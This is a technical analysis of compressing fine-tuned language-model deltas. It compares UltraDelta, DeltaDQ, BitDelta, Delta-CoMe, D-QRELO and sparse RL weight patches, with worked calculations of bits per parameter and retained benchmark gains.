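At both sizes, the UltraDelta models have higher average scores than the fine-tunes they approximate. At 7B, the margin is 0.20 points. The maths score fell by 2.79 points, or about 37 questions, while the programming score rose by 2.40 points, or four of the 164 problems in HumanEval. Because the average weights each test equally, those four problems almost offset the 37 questions. If the compressed model had solved one fewer programming problem, its average would have been below the original's.

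All three scores rose at 13B, but the programming gain is a single problem and the maths gain is about 15 questions. Testing conditions can have a much larger effect. Jiang and colleagues report 55.49 on GSM8K for the uncompressed WizardMath-7B, while Wang, Ye and colleagues report 41.55 for a model of the same name. If both groups used the same weights, the 14-point gap comes from the prompt or the scoring.

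Wang, Ye and colleagues suggest that the fine-tunes had overfitted, and that pruning and quantization correct some of this. That is possible, particularly as a $\gamma$ below 1 puts the compressed model, on average, between the base and the fine-tune. If training went too far in some direction, a shorter step may score better. But compression doesn't always raise scores. When they pruned 95 per cent of the deltas of eight fine-tunes of RoBERTa-base, a small model for classifying text, the score on a grammar test rose by 2.5 points, but the scores on the two tests with the most questions fell by 5.6 and 4.3.

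Whatever the cause, a higher score doesn't mean the compressed model is a closer copy of the original. Two models can get the same number of questions right and still disagree on many of them. To measure how closely the compressed model matches the original, we would need to compare their answers to each question, or the probabilities they assign to each token.

### The cost of recording positions

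A file that holds a pruned delta also has to record where the surviving entries belong. If a share $q = 1-p$ of $N$ entries survives, there is a huge number of possible arrangements, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is how many bits it takes to single one out. For large $N$, this comes to $N$ times the binary entropy:

$$H(q) = -q \log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

The result is the same for $p$ as for $q$. It is 1 bit per entry when half the entries survive. As fewer survive, it falls towards zero, but more slowly than the number of survivors does.

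In the 13B models, 3 per cent of the entries survive. At 4 bits each, their values take up

$$0.03 \times 4 = 0.12 \text{ bits per parameter}$$

which is a compression ratio of 133x. The positions add

$$H(0.03) = 0.152 + 0.043 \approx 0.194 \text{ bits per parameter}$$

The total is 0.314 bits per parameter, and the ratio drops to 51x. Each surviving change needs about 6.5 bits for its position and only 4 for its value. Plain column numbers would take more space, at 13 bits each for a row of 5,120 entries. Golomb coding stores the lengths of the runs of zeros between surviving changes, using shorter codes for shorter runs, and comes within 1 per cent of the entropy here.

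This almost certainly explains a discrepancy between two versions of the UltraDelta paper. In the version of May 2025, the abstract of *Breaking the Compression Ceiling* has a maximum of 133x for language models. The abstract that Wang, Ye and colleagues published at NeurIPS later that year has 50x, with the same description of the method. The maxima for other kinds of model fell too, and adding the position cost reproduces nearly all of them:

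| Model | Entries dropped | Bits for values | Bits for positions | Ratio, values only | Ratio with positions | Published maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-13B fine-tunes | 97% | 0.120 | 0.194 | 133x | 51x | 50x |
| ViT-L/14 (images) | 99% | 0.040 | 0.081 | 400x | 132x | 132x |
| BEiT-3 (images and text) | 90% | 0.400 | 0.469 | 40x | 18x | 18x |
| T5-base (text) | 99.5% | 0.020 | 0.045 | 800x | 245x | 224x |

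The exception is T5-base, which Papernotes' *Breaking the Compression Ceiling*, an online summary of the published version, lists at 224.6x. The formula gives 244.6x, so someone may have mistyped a digit. The summary looks machine-written and is weak evidence by itself, but its other figures fit. It lists the same average scores for the Llama 2 models as the May version, with compression ratios of 32.9x for 7B and 50.9x for 13B, and mentions Golomb coding of the zero runs. For the 7B models, where 5 per cent of entries survive, the calculation is $0.2 + 0.286 = 0.486$ bits per parameter, or 32.9x.

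UltraDelta still produces smaller files than BitDelta, even though BitDelta doesn't have to record positions. But at 13B, UltraDelta's compression ratio is about three times BitDelta's nominal 16x, not eight times.

The headline ratios for DeltaDQ, 128x for WizardMath-7B and 512x for WizardMath-70B, shrink further. After rounding the surviving entries to sixteen values, Jiang and colleagues sort them into eight matrices, each holding two neighbouring values. One bit tells the two values in a matrix apart, and the formula for the ratio counts only this bit. The other three bits are implicit in which matrix lists an entry's position, but the formula leaves positions out. With sixteen matrices, each holds a single value, so the formula divides by zero, and Jiang and colleagues put a dash in that row of their table. The score is 52.69 with four, eight or sixteen matrices because they add up to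 the same weights.

Counting 4 bits per survivor plus the binary entropy gives a more realistic size:

| Model | Entries dropped | Ratio as quoted | Bits per parameter | Ratio with positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath-7B | 87.5% | 128x | 1.04 | 15x |
| WizardMath-70B | 96.9% | 512x | 0.33 | 49x |

The compressed 70B model scored 79.90 against 81.80 for the original, so it kept about 93 per cent of the original's gain over the base.

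These figures all exclude the token tables, which UltraDelta, like BitDelta, leaves uncompressed. In a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the matrices inside the layers would take 0.50 GB, including the stored positions, and the two tables would take another 0.66 GB. Counting everything in the file raises the size from 0.31 to 0.7 bits per parameter.

### Regenerating the positions from a seed

The file needs to store positions only if the recipient can't work them out. A computer normally draws its random numbers from a generator that turns a short starting number, the seed, into a long sequence, and the same generator always produces the same sequence from the same seed. DARE's choices depend on this sequence and on $p$, not on the delta, so anyone who has the seed and $p$ can work out which entries survived. The file then needs only the seed, which takes a few bytes, and the surviving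 values in order. For a 13B model with 3 per cent of its entries kept at 4 bits each, that brings the size back to 0.12 bits per parameter.

The same trick works for DeltaDQ, because its groups have a fixed size and it chooses at random which changes to keep in each group. Its files would then take 0.5 bits per parameter for WizardMath-7B and 0.125 for WizardMath-70B. The resulting compression ratios, 32x and 128x, are still only a quarter of the quoted ones, because each change it keeps needs all 4 bits of its value.

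It is less clear whether UltraDelta's pruning can be reproduced from a seed. In the formula that Wang, Ye and colleagues give, every entry in a layer has the same chance of surviving, whatever its value, so a seed and one pruning rate per layer would be enough. But this is the same as applying DARE to the rounded delta, and in their tests on thirty image tasks, UltraDelta's pruning averaged 86.40 and DARE 81.58, both with 4-bit values. Their program may therefore keep an exact quota of the entries with each value. In that case, which entries survive depends on the delta, and the seed alone won't reproduce the selection.

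Magnitude pruning can't use a seed to specify which changes to keep, because the positions of the largest changes are information about the fine-tune. The same is true of the positions of the changed weights when training itself leaves most weights unchanged, as reinforcement learning often does.

Neither DeltaDQ nor UltraDelta uses a seed in this way. Jiang and colleagues store column numbers, which suit a server that has to multiply sparse matrices quickly, but a file that only has to be small doesn't need them. So although 133x overstates how much UltraDelta's stored files shrink, it is the more cautious figure for estimating how small a randomly pruned delta could be. At that ratio, the delta for the matrices inside the layers of a 13-billion-parameter model would take 0.19 GB.

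## Fine-tunes on large datasets need more bits

Most of the fine-tunes that compressed well differed very little from their bases. Li and colleagues found that the average size of a change was below 0.0008 for most of the models in earlier compression papers, but 0.002 to 0.004 for recent models such as Qwen3 and the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. When they compressed models of this kind, BitDelta lost an average of 56 per cent of the gain from fine-tuning. This is the strongest evidence against a general claim that one bit per parameter is enough.

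### More training data, larger changes

To test the effect of dataset size, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B four times with the same settings on examples from OpenMathInstruct-2, a collection of maths problems with worked solutions.

| Training examples | Average size of a change | Average singular value | Entropy of the delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.00049 | 0.018 | 8.93 |
| 300,000 | 0.00105 | 0.055 | 9.35 |
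| 5 million | 0.00149 | 0.097 | 9.62 |
| 14 million | 0.00215 | 0.127 | 9.84 |

With 140 times as much data, the average change was 4.4 times as large, and existing compression methods did markedly worse. More examples normally mean more training steps, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two caused the increase.

The entropy figures are harder to interpret. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to record which of a set of bins each entry falls into, and Li and colleagues don't define their bins. If every entry became 4.4 times as large, the entropy would rise by 2.1 bits with bins of fixed width, and not at all with bins that widen with the range. The measured rise of 0.91 bits fits neither case, so these figures alone don't show whether the delta only grew or also became more complicated.

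### Delta-CoMe: more bits for the larger singular values

The low-rank method keeps a few rank-1 pieces of the delta at 16 bits per number, and BitDelta uses one bit for every entry. *Delta-CoMe* (Ping, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combines the two ideas. It splits each delta matrix by singular value decomposition and stores the pieces with larger singular values more precisely.

For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, a budget of one bit per entry is 16.8 million bits. Each rank-1 piece has two vectors, with 8,192 numbers in total. Delta-CoMe stores the two largest pieces at 8 bits per number and the next 32 at 3 bits, which together use about 5 per cent of the budget. It uses the rest to store another 968 pieces at 2 bits, and drops the remaining 3,094, which have the smallest singular values. At 16 bits per number, the same budget would store only 128 pieces.

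The rounding follows GPTQ, a standard quantization method that requires no retraining. GPTQ runs sample text through the model and adjusts the numbers it hasn't rounded yet to offset errors from earlier rounding.

Ping and colleagues chose this mixture after comparing thirteen ways to allocate the same budget on WizardMath-7B. When all the pieces had the same precision, 3 bits worked best, scoring 51.8 on GSM8K, while 16 bits scored 43.3. The mixture of 8, 3 and 2 bits scored 53.6, close to the uncompressed model's 55.2. Because GSM8K is also one of the tests in their main results, the GSM8K score there is somewhat inflated.

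However, Delta-CoMe's advantage over BitDelta holds on other models. At one bit per parameter, the programming model Magicoder-7B retained 89 per cent of its gain on HumanEval with Delta-CoMe and 59 per cent with BitDelta. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, also at one bit, retained 96 per cent of its gain on GSM8K with Delta-CoMe and 68 per cent with BitDelta. WizardMath-7B retained 86 per cent with Delta-CoMe at half a bit, compared with 78 per cent with BitDelta at one bit.

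### D-QRELO: signs first, then a correction

D-QRELO, which Li and colleagues propose for heavily trained models, first approximates the delta with BitDelta's signs and a single scale per matrix. It then finds a low-rank approximation of the difference between the true delta and this first approximation.

The 2 by 2 example from BitDelta shows the second step. After the signs and the scale, the remainder was

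$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The nearest rank-1 matrix is

$$\hat{R} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.04 & 0.19 \\ 0.07 & 0.31 \end{pmatrix}$$

Adding this correction to the first approximation cuts the missing share of the delta's squared size from 28 per cent to 0.6 per cent. The correction saves no space in a matrix this small, because its two vectors of two numbers take as much room as the matrix. In a 4096 by 4096 matrix, a correction of rank 128 at 16 bits per number brings the total to 2 bits per entry.

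D-QRELO needs no sample text and no training. It uses at least one bit per parameter, because the signs alone take that much. The correction takes a second bit, which could be reduced. Ping and colleagues found 16 bits per number wasteful for singular vectors, and storing the correction at 4 bits per number would reduce the total to 1.25 bits per parameter, though Li and colleagues don't test this.

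The comparison of methods used five fine-tunes: a maths model based on Llama 3.1 8B, an image-reading model from the Qwen2 family, and three models from the Qwen3 family. The last column leaves out the two image tests that lack a base score.

| Method | Bits per parameter | Gain lost, twelve tests | Gain lost, ten text tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pruning | 2, without positions | 86% | 87% |
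| Magnitude pruning | 2, without positions | 53% | 51% |
| BitDelta | 1 | 56% | 65% |
| Low-rank approximation | 2 | 36% | 40% |
| Delta-CoMe | 2 | 14% | 15% |
| D-QRELO | 2 | 6% | 7% |

BitDelta had half as many bits as the other methods, so its row isn't a fair comparison. In a separate, more informative experiment, low-rank approximation at one bit per parameter lost 59 per cent, about as much as the signs did. Doubling its rank cut the loss to 36 per cent, while adding the signs of the remainder instead cut it to 9 per cent. Taking the signs first and then adding a low-rank correction cut it to 6 per cent. The two kinds of approximation evidently capture different parts of the delta. Li and colleagues don't report results for a second set of signs, which would also have added one bit per parameter.

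BitDelta's loss of 56 per cent probably overstates what one well-tuned bit per parameter would lose. Li and colleagues seem to have tested BitDelta without tuning its scales, because its results are identical to those of D-QRELO's first step alone on all twelve tests in the same experiment, and that step uses the plain average as its scale. Tuning the scales greatly improved retention in Liu's tests.

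### Distilled reasoning models

The hardest cases are the DeepSeek-R1 distillations, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on solutions written by R1, its large reasoning model. These are their scores on AIME 2024, a competition of 30 difficult maths problems, with BitDelta at 1 bit per parameter and the other two methods at 2 bits:

| Distilled model | Base | Fine-tune | BitDelta | Delta-CoMe | D-QRELO | Retention with D-QRELO |
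|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 0 | 44.17 | 0.83 | 5.83 | 23.83 | 54% |
| Qwen, 14B | 6.67 | 61.67 | 0 | 47.00 | 57.50 | 92% |
| Qwen, 32B | 8.33 | 67.50 | 0 | 53.33 | 62.50 | 92% |

The second bit makes the difference between total failure and a nearly intact model for the two Qwen distillations. For the 32-billion-parameter one, the delta would take about 8 GB, an eighth of the full model. The Llama distillation loses almost half of its gain even at 2 bits. (Li and colleagues write that they averaged four attempts per problem, but a score of 23.83 isn't possible with 120 answers, so the actual number of attempts is uncertain.)

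*Principled SVD-based Delta Compression via Quantization Error Minimization* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first titled *Enhancing Delta Compression in LLMs via SVD-based Quantization Error Minimization*) tested two of these distillations at one bit per parameter and reports better results. BitDelta again collapsed on the 7B Qwen distillation, scoring 1.4 on Math500, a set of 500 competition problems, where the base scored 70.6. On the 14B distillation, however, BitDelta scored 82.8 on Math500 and 23.3 on AIME. Li and colleagues report 20.95 on the related MATH test and 0 on AIME for the same model.

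The two groups sampled answers differently, but that can hardly explain a 60-point gap. Tuned scales might explain it, if only one group used them. Whatever the cause, BitDelta's total failure on the 14B model doesn't seem to be an inevitable result of storing one bit per parameter.

Xiong and colleagues also present a refinement of Delta-CoMe called PrinMix. It estimates the error that each precision would cause in each piece of the delta, then has an optimiser choose the precisions that minimise the total error within the budget. Compressing a 7B model takes 1.1 hours on one processor. This is how much of the gain the 7B and 14B Qwen distillations retained at one bit per parameter:

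| Method | 7B, Math500 | 7B, AIME | 14B, Math500 | 14B, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitDelta | −449% | −72% | 58% | 54% |
| Delta-CoMe | 77% | 57% | 1% | 58% |
| PrinMix | 79% | 86% | 35% | 76% |

These percentages are rough because each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points and the base models were already good at Math500, which left little gain to measure there. They still show that 1 bit per parameter can preserve most of a reasoning model's AIME gain, though less reliably than 2 bits.

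No independent group appears to have repeated the data-scale experiment or tested D-QRELO. In *Skill Weaving*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe D-QRELO but don't list it among the methods they compare with their own. Their paper also shares an author, Jing Li, with Li's paper.

### Why larger deltas compress worse

Li and colleagues attribute the need for more bits to the size of the changes. Multiplying every entry of a delta by a factor $c$ multiplies its singular values by $c$ and the squared error of a low-rank approximation by $c^2$. They make a similar argument for BitDelta, which maps large changes to fixed points such as −1 and 1.

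The points in BitDelta aren't fixed, however, because the scale equals the average size of the changes and grows with them. In both methods the error grows exactly as fast as the delta:

$$\frac{\lVert c\Delta - c\hat{\Delta} \rVert^2}{\lVert c\Delta \rVert^2} = \frac{\lVert \Delta - \hat{\Delta} \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta \rVert^2}$$

A delta that is larger but otherwise the same therefore loses the same share of its squared size. If size alone causes the harm, the harm must come from the absolute error, which would mean that the base model can tolerate only a limited amount of noise in its weights.

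Some of the scores support this. BitDelta lowered the 32B Qwen distillation's MATH score to 22.75, below the base model's 62.40, so the error damaged abilities the model had before fine-tuning rather than only weakening the effect of fine-tuning. In Li's measurements, the average change was 4.4 times as large with 14 million examples as with 100,000, which would make the squared error 19 times as large.

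In the data-scale experiment, the deltas' average singular value became 7.0 times as large, while their average entry became only 4.4 times as large. The squares of a matrix's singular values add up to the sum of its squared entries, and for a given sum, the average singular value is highest when all the singular values are equal. So unless the distribution of the entries changed a lot, the singular values must have become more equal. A low-rank approximation then misses a larger share of the delta, whatever the delta's size. Most of this shift had happened by 5 million examples.

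The direction of the changes matters as well. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, measured how much a delta alters a model's next-token predictions, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Shuffling the signs of the delta at random keeps the size of every change but destroys the pattern. Let $\rho$ be the effect of the real delta divided by the average effect of the shuffled ones. If DARE drops a share $p$ of the entries, the damage relative to the delta's own effect is approximately

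$$\text{relative damage} \approx \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1}{\rho}$$

The first factor comes from DARE's variance. The formula doesn't include the size of the delta, because multiplying all the changes by $c$ multiplies both the damage and the delta's own effect by $c^2$. Shiromani checked the formula on six published deltas. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, where $\rho$ is 18.4, it predicts damage of 5 per cent when half the entries are dropped and 49 per cent when nine tenths are dropped. The measured values were 5 and 53 per cent.

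For two SFT versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo-3, $\rho$ is only 3.0 and 3.5. Dropping nine tenths of the entries in their deltas should change the predictions more than twice as much as the fine-tuning did. Heavily trained deltas may generally have this problem. As training moved the weights farther from the base in Shiromani's controlled SFT runs, the delta's effect kept falling relative to that of a random change of the same size. Long fine-tuning therefore seems to produce deltas that are large relative to their effect, and in which noise does relatively more harm.

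The formula ignores the delta's absolute size, which is a mistake for the largest deltas. The 1.5B Qwen distillation of DeepSeek-R1 has a delta 12 per cent as large as its weights, measured by the square root of the sum of squares. Dropping half of the delta's entries did 2.1 times the damage the formula predicted. Li and colleagues are therefore probably right that absolute error matters. But a heavily trained fine-tune also needs more bits because its delta has equal singular values and a low $\rho$, and scaling the delta down wouldn't change either.

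### Which abilities suffer most

In Li and colleagues' results, compressed models retained less of the gain from fine-tuning on harder tasks. D-QRELO preserved 95 per cent of the maths model's gain on GSM8K and 94 per cent on the harder MATH. For the Llama distillation of R1, retention fell from 88 per cent on MATH to 54 per cent on AIME, and it declined across MATH's five levels of difficulty. The two Qwen3 models tested on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, retained 73 and 77 per cent, their lowest retention on any test. Retention was much higher for following instructions about the form of an answer, at 93 and 101 per cent.

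Hard problems also tend to require long answers, which may explain part of the pattern. Suppose, for illustration, that compression gives each token a one in 10,000 chance of derailing the solution. An answer of 200 tokens would then avoid derailment 98 per cent of the time, but one of 10,000 tokens would do so only 37 per cent of the time. A real model can notice and correct some of its mistakes. But Li and colleagues allowed the R1 distillations up to 20,000 tokens per answer, so a small error rate per token had many chances to matter, and a test with short answers could miss the damage.

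The base model matters too. The Qwen distillations retained more than the Llama one on every task that Li and colleagues compared. One possible reason is that Qwen's base models could already do much of the maths. The 14B base scores 64.15 on MATH and the Llama base 2.60, so nearly all of the Llama distillation's maths ability had to come from the delta. That can't be the whole explanation, because the maths model started from the same Llama base and still retained 94 per cent of its MATH gain.

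### Sensitive layers and modules

Li and colleagues also compressed one quarter of a model's layers at a time. Compressing the first quarter usually hurt performance most, while compressing the last layers often caused almost no loss. This seems to contradict other groups' measurements of error inside the models. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, Xiong and colleagues found that BitDelta's average error in a layer's output was about ten times as large in the last ten layers as in the first nine. In WizardMath-7B, Ping and colleagues also found the smallest errors in the early layers.

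The two findings are compatible, because an error in an early layer passes through all the later ones and can grow, while an error near the end affects few other layers. Choosing each layer's precision by its local error may therefore give the early layers too few bits.

The MLP blocks (the large matrices that process each token separately) cause the most total loss of any module type, roughly in proportion to their share of the parameters. Attention matrices and token tables cause more loss per parameter. The 1 GB estimate for Llama-3.1-8B may therefore be too low, because it assumes that signs would be enough for the token tables.

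Normalization layers, which rescale the numbers that pass between the other layers, are the smallest parts of the model and the most sensitive to compression. D-QRELO prunes their weights by magnitude, which causes a disproportionate loss of performance, especially in the Llama distillation of R1, the model on which D-QRELO performed worst. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has only about 266,000 normalization weights, which take up half a megabyte at 16 bits. Anyone trying to make a good copy would leave them uncompressed, so the 54 per cent retention on AIME is probably lower than it needs to be.

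### Continued pretraining

The most heavily trained deltas arise when a developer resumes pretraining on a large body of new text before any fine-tuning. Code Llama is Llama 2 after further training on 500 billion tokens, mostly of code. Yu and colleagues, who introduced DARE, tested the method's limits by computing the delta of WizardCoder-Python-13B, a fine-tune of Code Llama, against both Code Llama and Llama 2. Most weights differed from Code Llama's by less than 0.0002, but many differed from Llama 2's by more than 0.01. Dropping just 10 per cent of the delta from Llama 2 reduced the model's HumanEval score from 63.41 to 0.

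The size of the delta needed to rebuild a model therefore depends on which ancestor is public. Code Llama is public, so anyone with WizardCoder's small delta could rebuild WizardCoder. If Code Llama's developer had kept it secret, they would have needed the large delta from the earlier public base.

*DARE the Extreme* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports the same limit in a version of Llama 2-7B trained on two maths datasets, one of them the large corpus Proof-Pile-2. The average change was 0.017, eight times that of Li's model trained on 14 million examples, and randomly pruning more than 10 per cent of the entries caused a substantial loss.

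Shiromani's measurements of ordinary pretraining also suggest that training on large datasets produces deltas that need more bits. Two long stretches at the end of Olmo-3's pretraining changed the weights by 37 and 38 per cent of their overall size, more than twice as much as SFT did later. For these deltas $\rho$ is about 0.9, so their signs have no more effect than random signs would. Even dropping half of a delta's entries should do more damage than the delta's own effect.

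All these results concern random pruning, the method most vulnerable to large deltas. There seem to be no published measurements of how much a continued-pretraining delta retains at 1 or 2 bits per parameter. The nearest case may be Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 given extensive further training so that it can read images. Xiong and colleagues found its delta 10 times as large as that of a Qwen2.5 programming fine-tune. A delta of this size is evidently still compressible, since PrinMix at one bit per parameter scored 52.4 on GQA, a test of questions about images, compared with 60.5 for the uncompressed model. BitDelta, also at one bit per parameter, scored 0.

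The number of bits needed also has an upper limit, because a model can be quantized without a base. Ping and colleagues quantized all of WizardMath-7B to 4 bits per parameter, and its GSM8K score fell from 55.2 at full precision to 49.36. The quantized Magicoder scored 66.2 on a programming test, half a point less than the original. If a delta needs more than about 4 bits per parameter, using the public base no longer saves space, and the file to worry about is a compressed copy of the entire model, which takes up about 4 GB for 8 billion parameters.

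## Changes made by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning often leaves most weights exactly as they were in the starting model. An unchanged weight takes almost no space in a delta, so a fairly small file can restore an RL fine-tune without loss. Supervised fine-tuning changes nearly every weight, so compression has to store each change coarsely or discard most of the changes.

### How many weights change

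*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares ten published models, covering seven training algorithms, with their versions from just before reinforcement learning (RL). Between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights were unchanged, which the paper summarises as RL updating 5 to 30 per cent of the parameters. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying more than 8,000 steps of RL directly to a base model, 86 per cent of the weights were unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 per cent of the weights unchanged in the models that the paper checked.

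These figures understate the changes, because they count two weights as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001. The gap between neighbouring BF16 values shrinks with the size of the weight, and for weights below about 0.002 it is smaller than this tolerance. A small weight can therefore move to a different BF16 value and still count as unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues repeat the count in their appendix with a tolerance a thousand times smaller, which raises the changed share considerably for some models:

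| Model | Algorithm | Changed, tolerance 0.00001 | Changed, tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 5% | 12% |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 19% | 24% |
| Eurus-7B | KTO | 4% | 28% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 31% | 32% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 19% | 48% |
| Mistral ORPO alpha | ORPO | 47% | 50% |

A lossless file has to include all of these changes, so for this purpose the range is 12 to 50 per cent.

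*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) criticises the fixed tolerance and uses a test equivalent to comparing the stored BF16 values bit by bit. Between 8 and 64 per cent of the weights changed in its twelve RL models, compared with 81 to 99 per cent in its three SFT models. The two RL models with the most changes, both above 60 per cent, are versions of ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with an unusually long training run of over 3,000 steps on maths, code, science questions and logic puzzles.

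Mukherjee and colleagues tracked one RL run in which the unchanged share fell at first and then levelled off at around 80 per cent. They conjectured that further training matters less and less. Long training took the unchanged share well below that level in the ProRL models, but not in R1-Zero.

The type of training data seems to matter more than whether the method counts as RL. When Mukherjee and colleagues applied SFT to correct answers that the model itself had written, about 90 per cent of the weights stayed the same. DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers, left only about 7 per cent unchanged when the model had no earlier training on similar answers. They explain that a model needs little adjustment to learn from text it was already likely to produce. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found a similar pattern in models' behaviour in *RL's Razor*, where RL changed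 a model's predictions on a new task less than SFT did at the same score. The size of a confidential model's delta therefore can't be judged just from knowing that it is an RL fine-tune, but its owner can measure it by counting the changed weights.

### Sparse but not low-rank

A sparse matrix, one whose entries are mostly zero, can still have a high rank. If a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has non-zero entries along its whole diagonal and zeros elsewhere, only one entry in 4,096 is non-zero. But no row is a combination of the others, so the rank is 4,096, the highest possible. If the diagonal entries are all equal, the best rank-16 approximation keeps 16 of them and misses 99.6 per cent of the sum of the squared entries. Conversely, a matrix in which every entry is 0.0003 has no zeros but has a rank of 1.

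RL deltas are more like the diagonal matrix. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the deltas in four models had average ranks of 99.2 to 99.8 per cent of the maximum. The changes were spread over nearly all the matrices in similar proportions, but the normalization layers hardly changed. An exact file therefore has to list individual entries throughout the model rather than store a pair of thin matrices.

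A full-rank update can still have a good low-rank approximation. The rank counts every nonzero singular value, however small, so rounding alone can make a low-rank update full-rank by adding small, irregular errors to its entries. The rank alone therefore doesn't show whether a few directions account for most of the useful change.

### How rounding hides small updates

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) explains how training can update nearly every weight yet leave most of the stored weights unchanged. The paper's compression system is called PULSE.

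Training software usually keeps two copies of each weight. The optimisation algorithm updates a master copy in FP32, a 32-bit format, and the software then rounds it to BF16 for the model's computations. With seven mantissa bits, BF16 has 128 values between one power of two and the next, so the gaps between values are wider for larger weights. Rounding gives a new BF16 value only when the master copy passes the midpoint between two neighbours. If the master copy starts exactly on a BF16 value, the distance to that midpoint is between $|w|/512$ and $|w|/256$. Miahi and Belilovsky use the larger figure as a rule of thumb, so an update $u$ changes the BF16 weight only if

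$$|u| \gtrsim \frac{|w|}{256}$$

The learning rate largely determines the size of an update. Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running measure of the gradient's size. Large and small gradients therefore produce similar steps, usually about as big as the learning rate. At a typical RL learning rate of 0.000003, a single step can normally change only weights smaller than $256 \times 0.000003$, or about 0.0008. In the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky measured, 95 to 98 per cent of the weights were larger than that.

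For a weight of 0.01, the nearest BF16 value is 0.0100098, the next one up is 0.0100708, and the midpoint between them is 0.0100403. One update of 0.000003 moves the master copy to 0.0100128, which rounds back to 0.0100098, so the model computes with the same weight as before. If every update pushes the weight upwards, the master copy reaches 0.0100398 after ten steps, just below the midpoint. The eleventh step takes it to 0.0100428, and the BF16 weight jumps to 0.0100708. The rule of thumb gives about 13 steps. If the updates keep changing direction, the BF16 weight may never change. Without a master copy it can't change, because rounding erases each update before the next.

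SFT usually uses a higher learning rate than RL, so its updates cross these midpoints more often. In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, RL became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005.

### Patches for a single training step

This sparsity is useful when one group of processors trains a model and another group, perhaps in a different city, generates the answers to be scored. The second group needs the new weights after every step or every few steps. PULSE compares the old and new BF16 weights and sends a patch with only the positions and new values of the weights that changed.

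Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on competition maths problems for 400 steps. On average, a step left about 99 per cent of the weights unchanged, and even the worst steps left more than 98 per cent unchanged. They report that a patch for a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 140 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the full model. The size depends on the learning rate. At a rate of 0.000003, their default compression made patches 79 times smaller than the model, or about 180 megabytes. At 0.000001, patches averaged 108 megabytes in a live run over the public internet. The recipients verified with checksums that every patch restored the trainer's BF16 weights exactly.

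*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends this to much larger models. Its lossless patches are 60 to 101 times smaller than the full weights for four models with 8 to 671 billion parameters. Each changed weight takes about 3.2 bytes, with 2 bytes for the distance from the previous changed weight and 1.2 for the new value after compression. For the 671-billion-parameter model, the paper assumes that 0.77 per cent of the weights change per update, so a patch in this format would still take about 17 GB.

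A patch of 140 megabytes isn't a copy of the fine-tune, because it records the effect of one step, and the recipient needs all the earlier patches too. Over a run of 400 steps they add up to

$$400 \times 140 \text{ MB} = 56 \text{ GB}$$

which is four times the size of the model.

However, the sum of the patches overstates what a recipient needs, because many of the same weights change repeatedly and some return to their earlier values. Miahi and Belilovsky found that fewer than 2 per cent of the weights differed after eight steps, although eight sets of 1 per cent with no overlap would make 8 per cent. In one of Hu's runs, about three quarters of the weights that changed at the tenth update had already changed at an earlier one. Mukherjee and colleagues compared 21 checkpoints from an RL run and found that about 7 per cent of the weights changed between each one and the next. Those changes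 would add up to 140 per cent of the model, but only 23 per cent of the weights differed from their starting values at the end of the run.

Someone who wants the finished model needs only the difference between the final weights and the base, which is larger than one patch but much smaller than all the patches combined.

### Lossless size of the whole change

Each changed weight needs a position and a value. If a share $q$ of the weights changed and each new value takes $b$ bits, the file needs about

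$$H(q) + q\,b \text{ bits per parameter}$$

where $H(q)$ is the binary entropy, which gives the position cost just as it does for a pruned delta. It is 0.47 bits per parameter when 10 per cent of the weights changed, and 0.88 when 30 per cent did.

The choice of $b$ makes a large difference. The 1.2 bytes in Hu's format are 9.6 bits, but that format stores the new value without using the old one. A recipient who has the base needs to know only whether the weight rose or fell, and by how many BF16 steps. That number is probably small. If 400 updates of 0.000003 pointed in random directions, a weight would typically drift by $0.000003 \times \sqrt{400}$, or 0.00006, which is about one BF16 step for a weight of 0.01. Smaller weights would move by more steps, because their steps are finer. Three bits per changed weight, one for the direction and two for the number of steps, is a plausible average,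 but this is an assumption.

The table gives the size in bits per parameter, with the size for a 7-billion-parameter model in brackets. The first column of sizes uses Hu's format, which takes 25.6 bits per changed weight for the position and value together. The other two use the binary entropy for positions.

| Weights changed | Hu's format, 25.6 bits in all | 9.6 bits per value | 3 bits per value |
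|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 (2.2 GB) | 1.4 (1.3 GB) | 0.8 (0.7 GB) |
| 30% | 7.7 (6.7 GB) | 3.8 (3.3 GB) | 1.8 (1.6 GB) |
| 60% | 15.4 (13.4 GB) | 6.7 (5.9 GB) | 2.8 (2.4 GB) |

Hu's format suits patches that change fewer than 1% of the weights. It would save almost nothing on a long run like ProRL's, but a better encoding would still make the patch several times smaller than the model.

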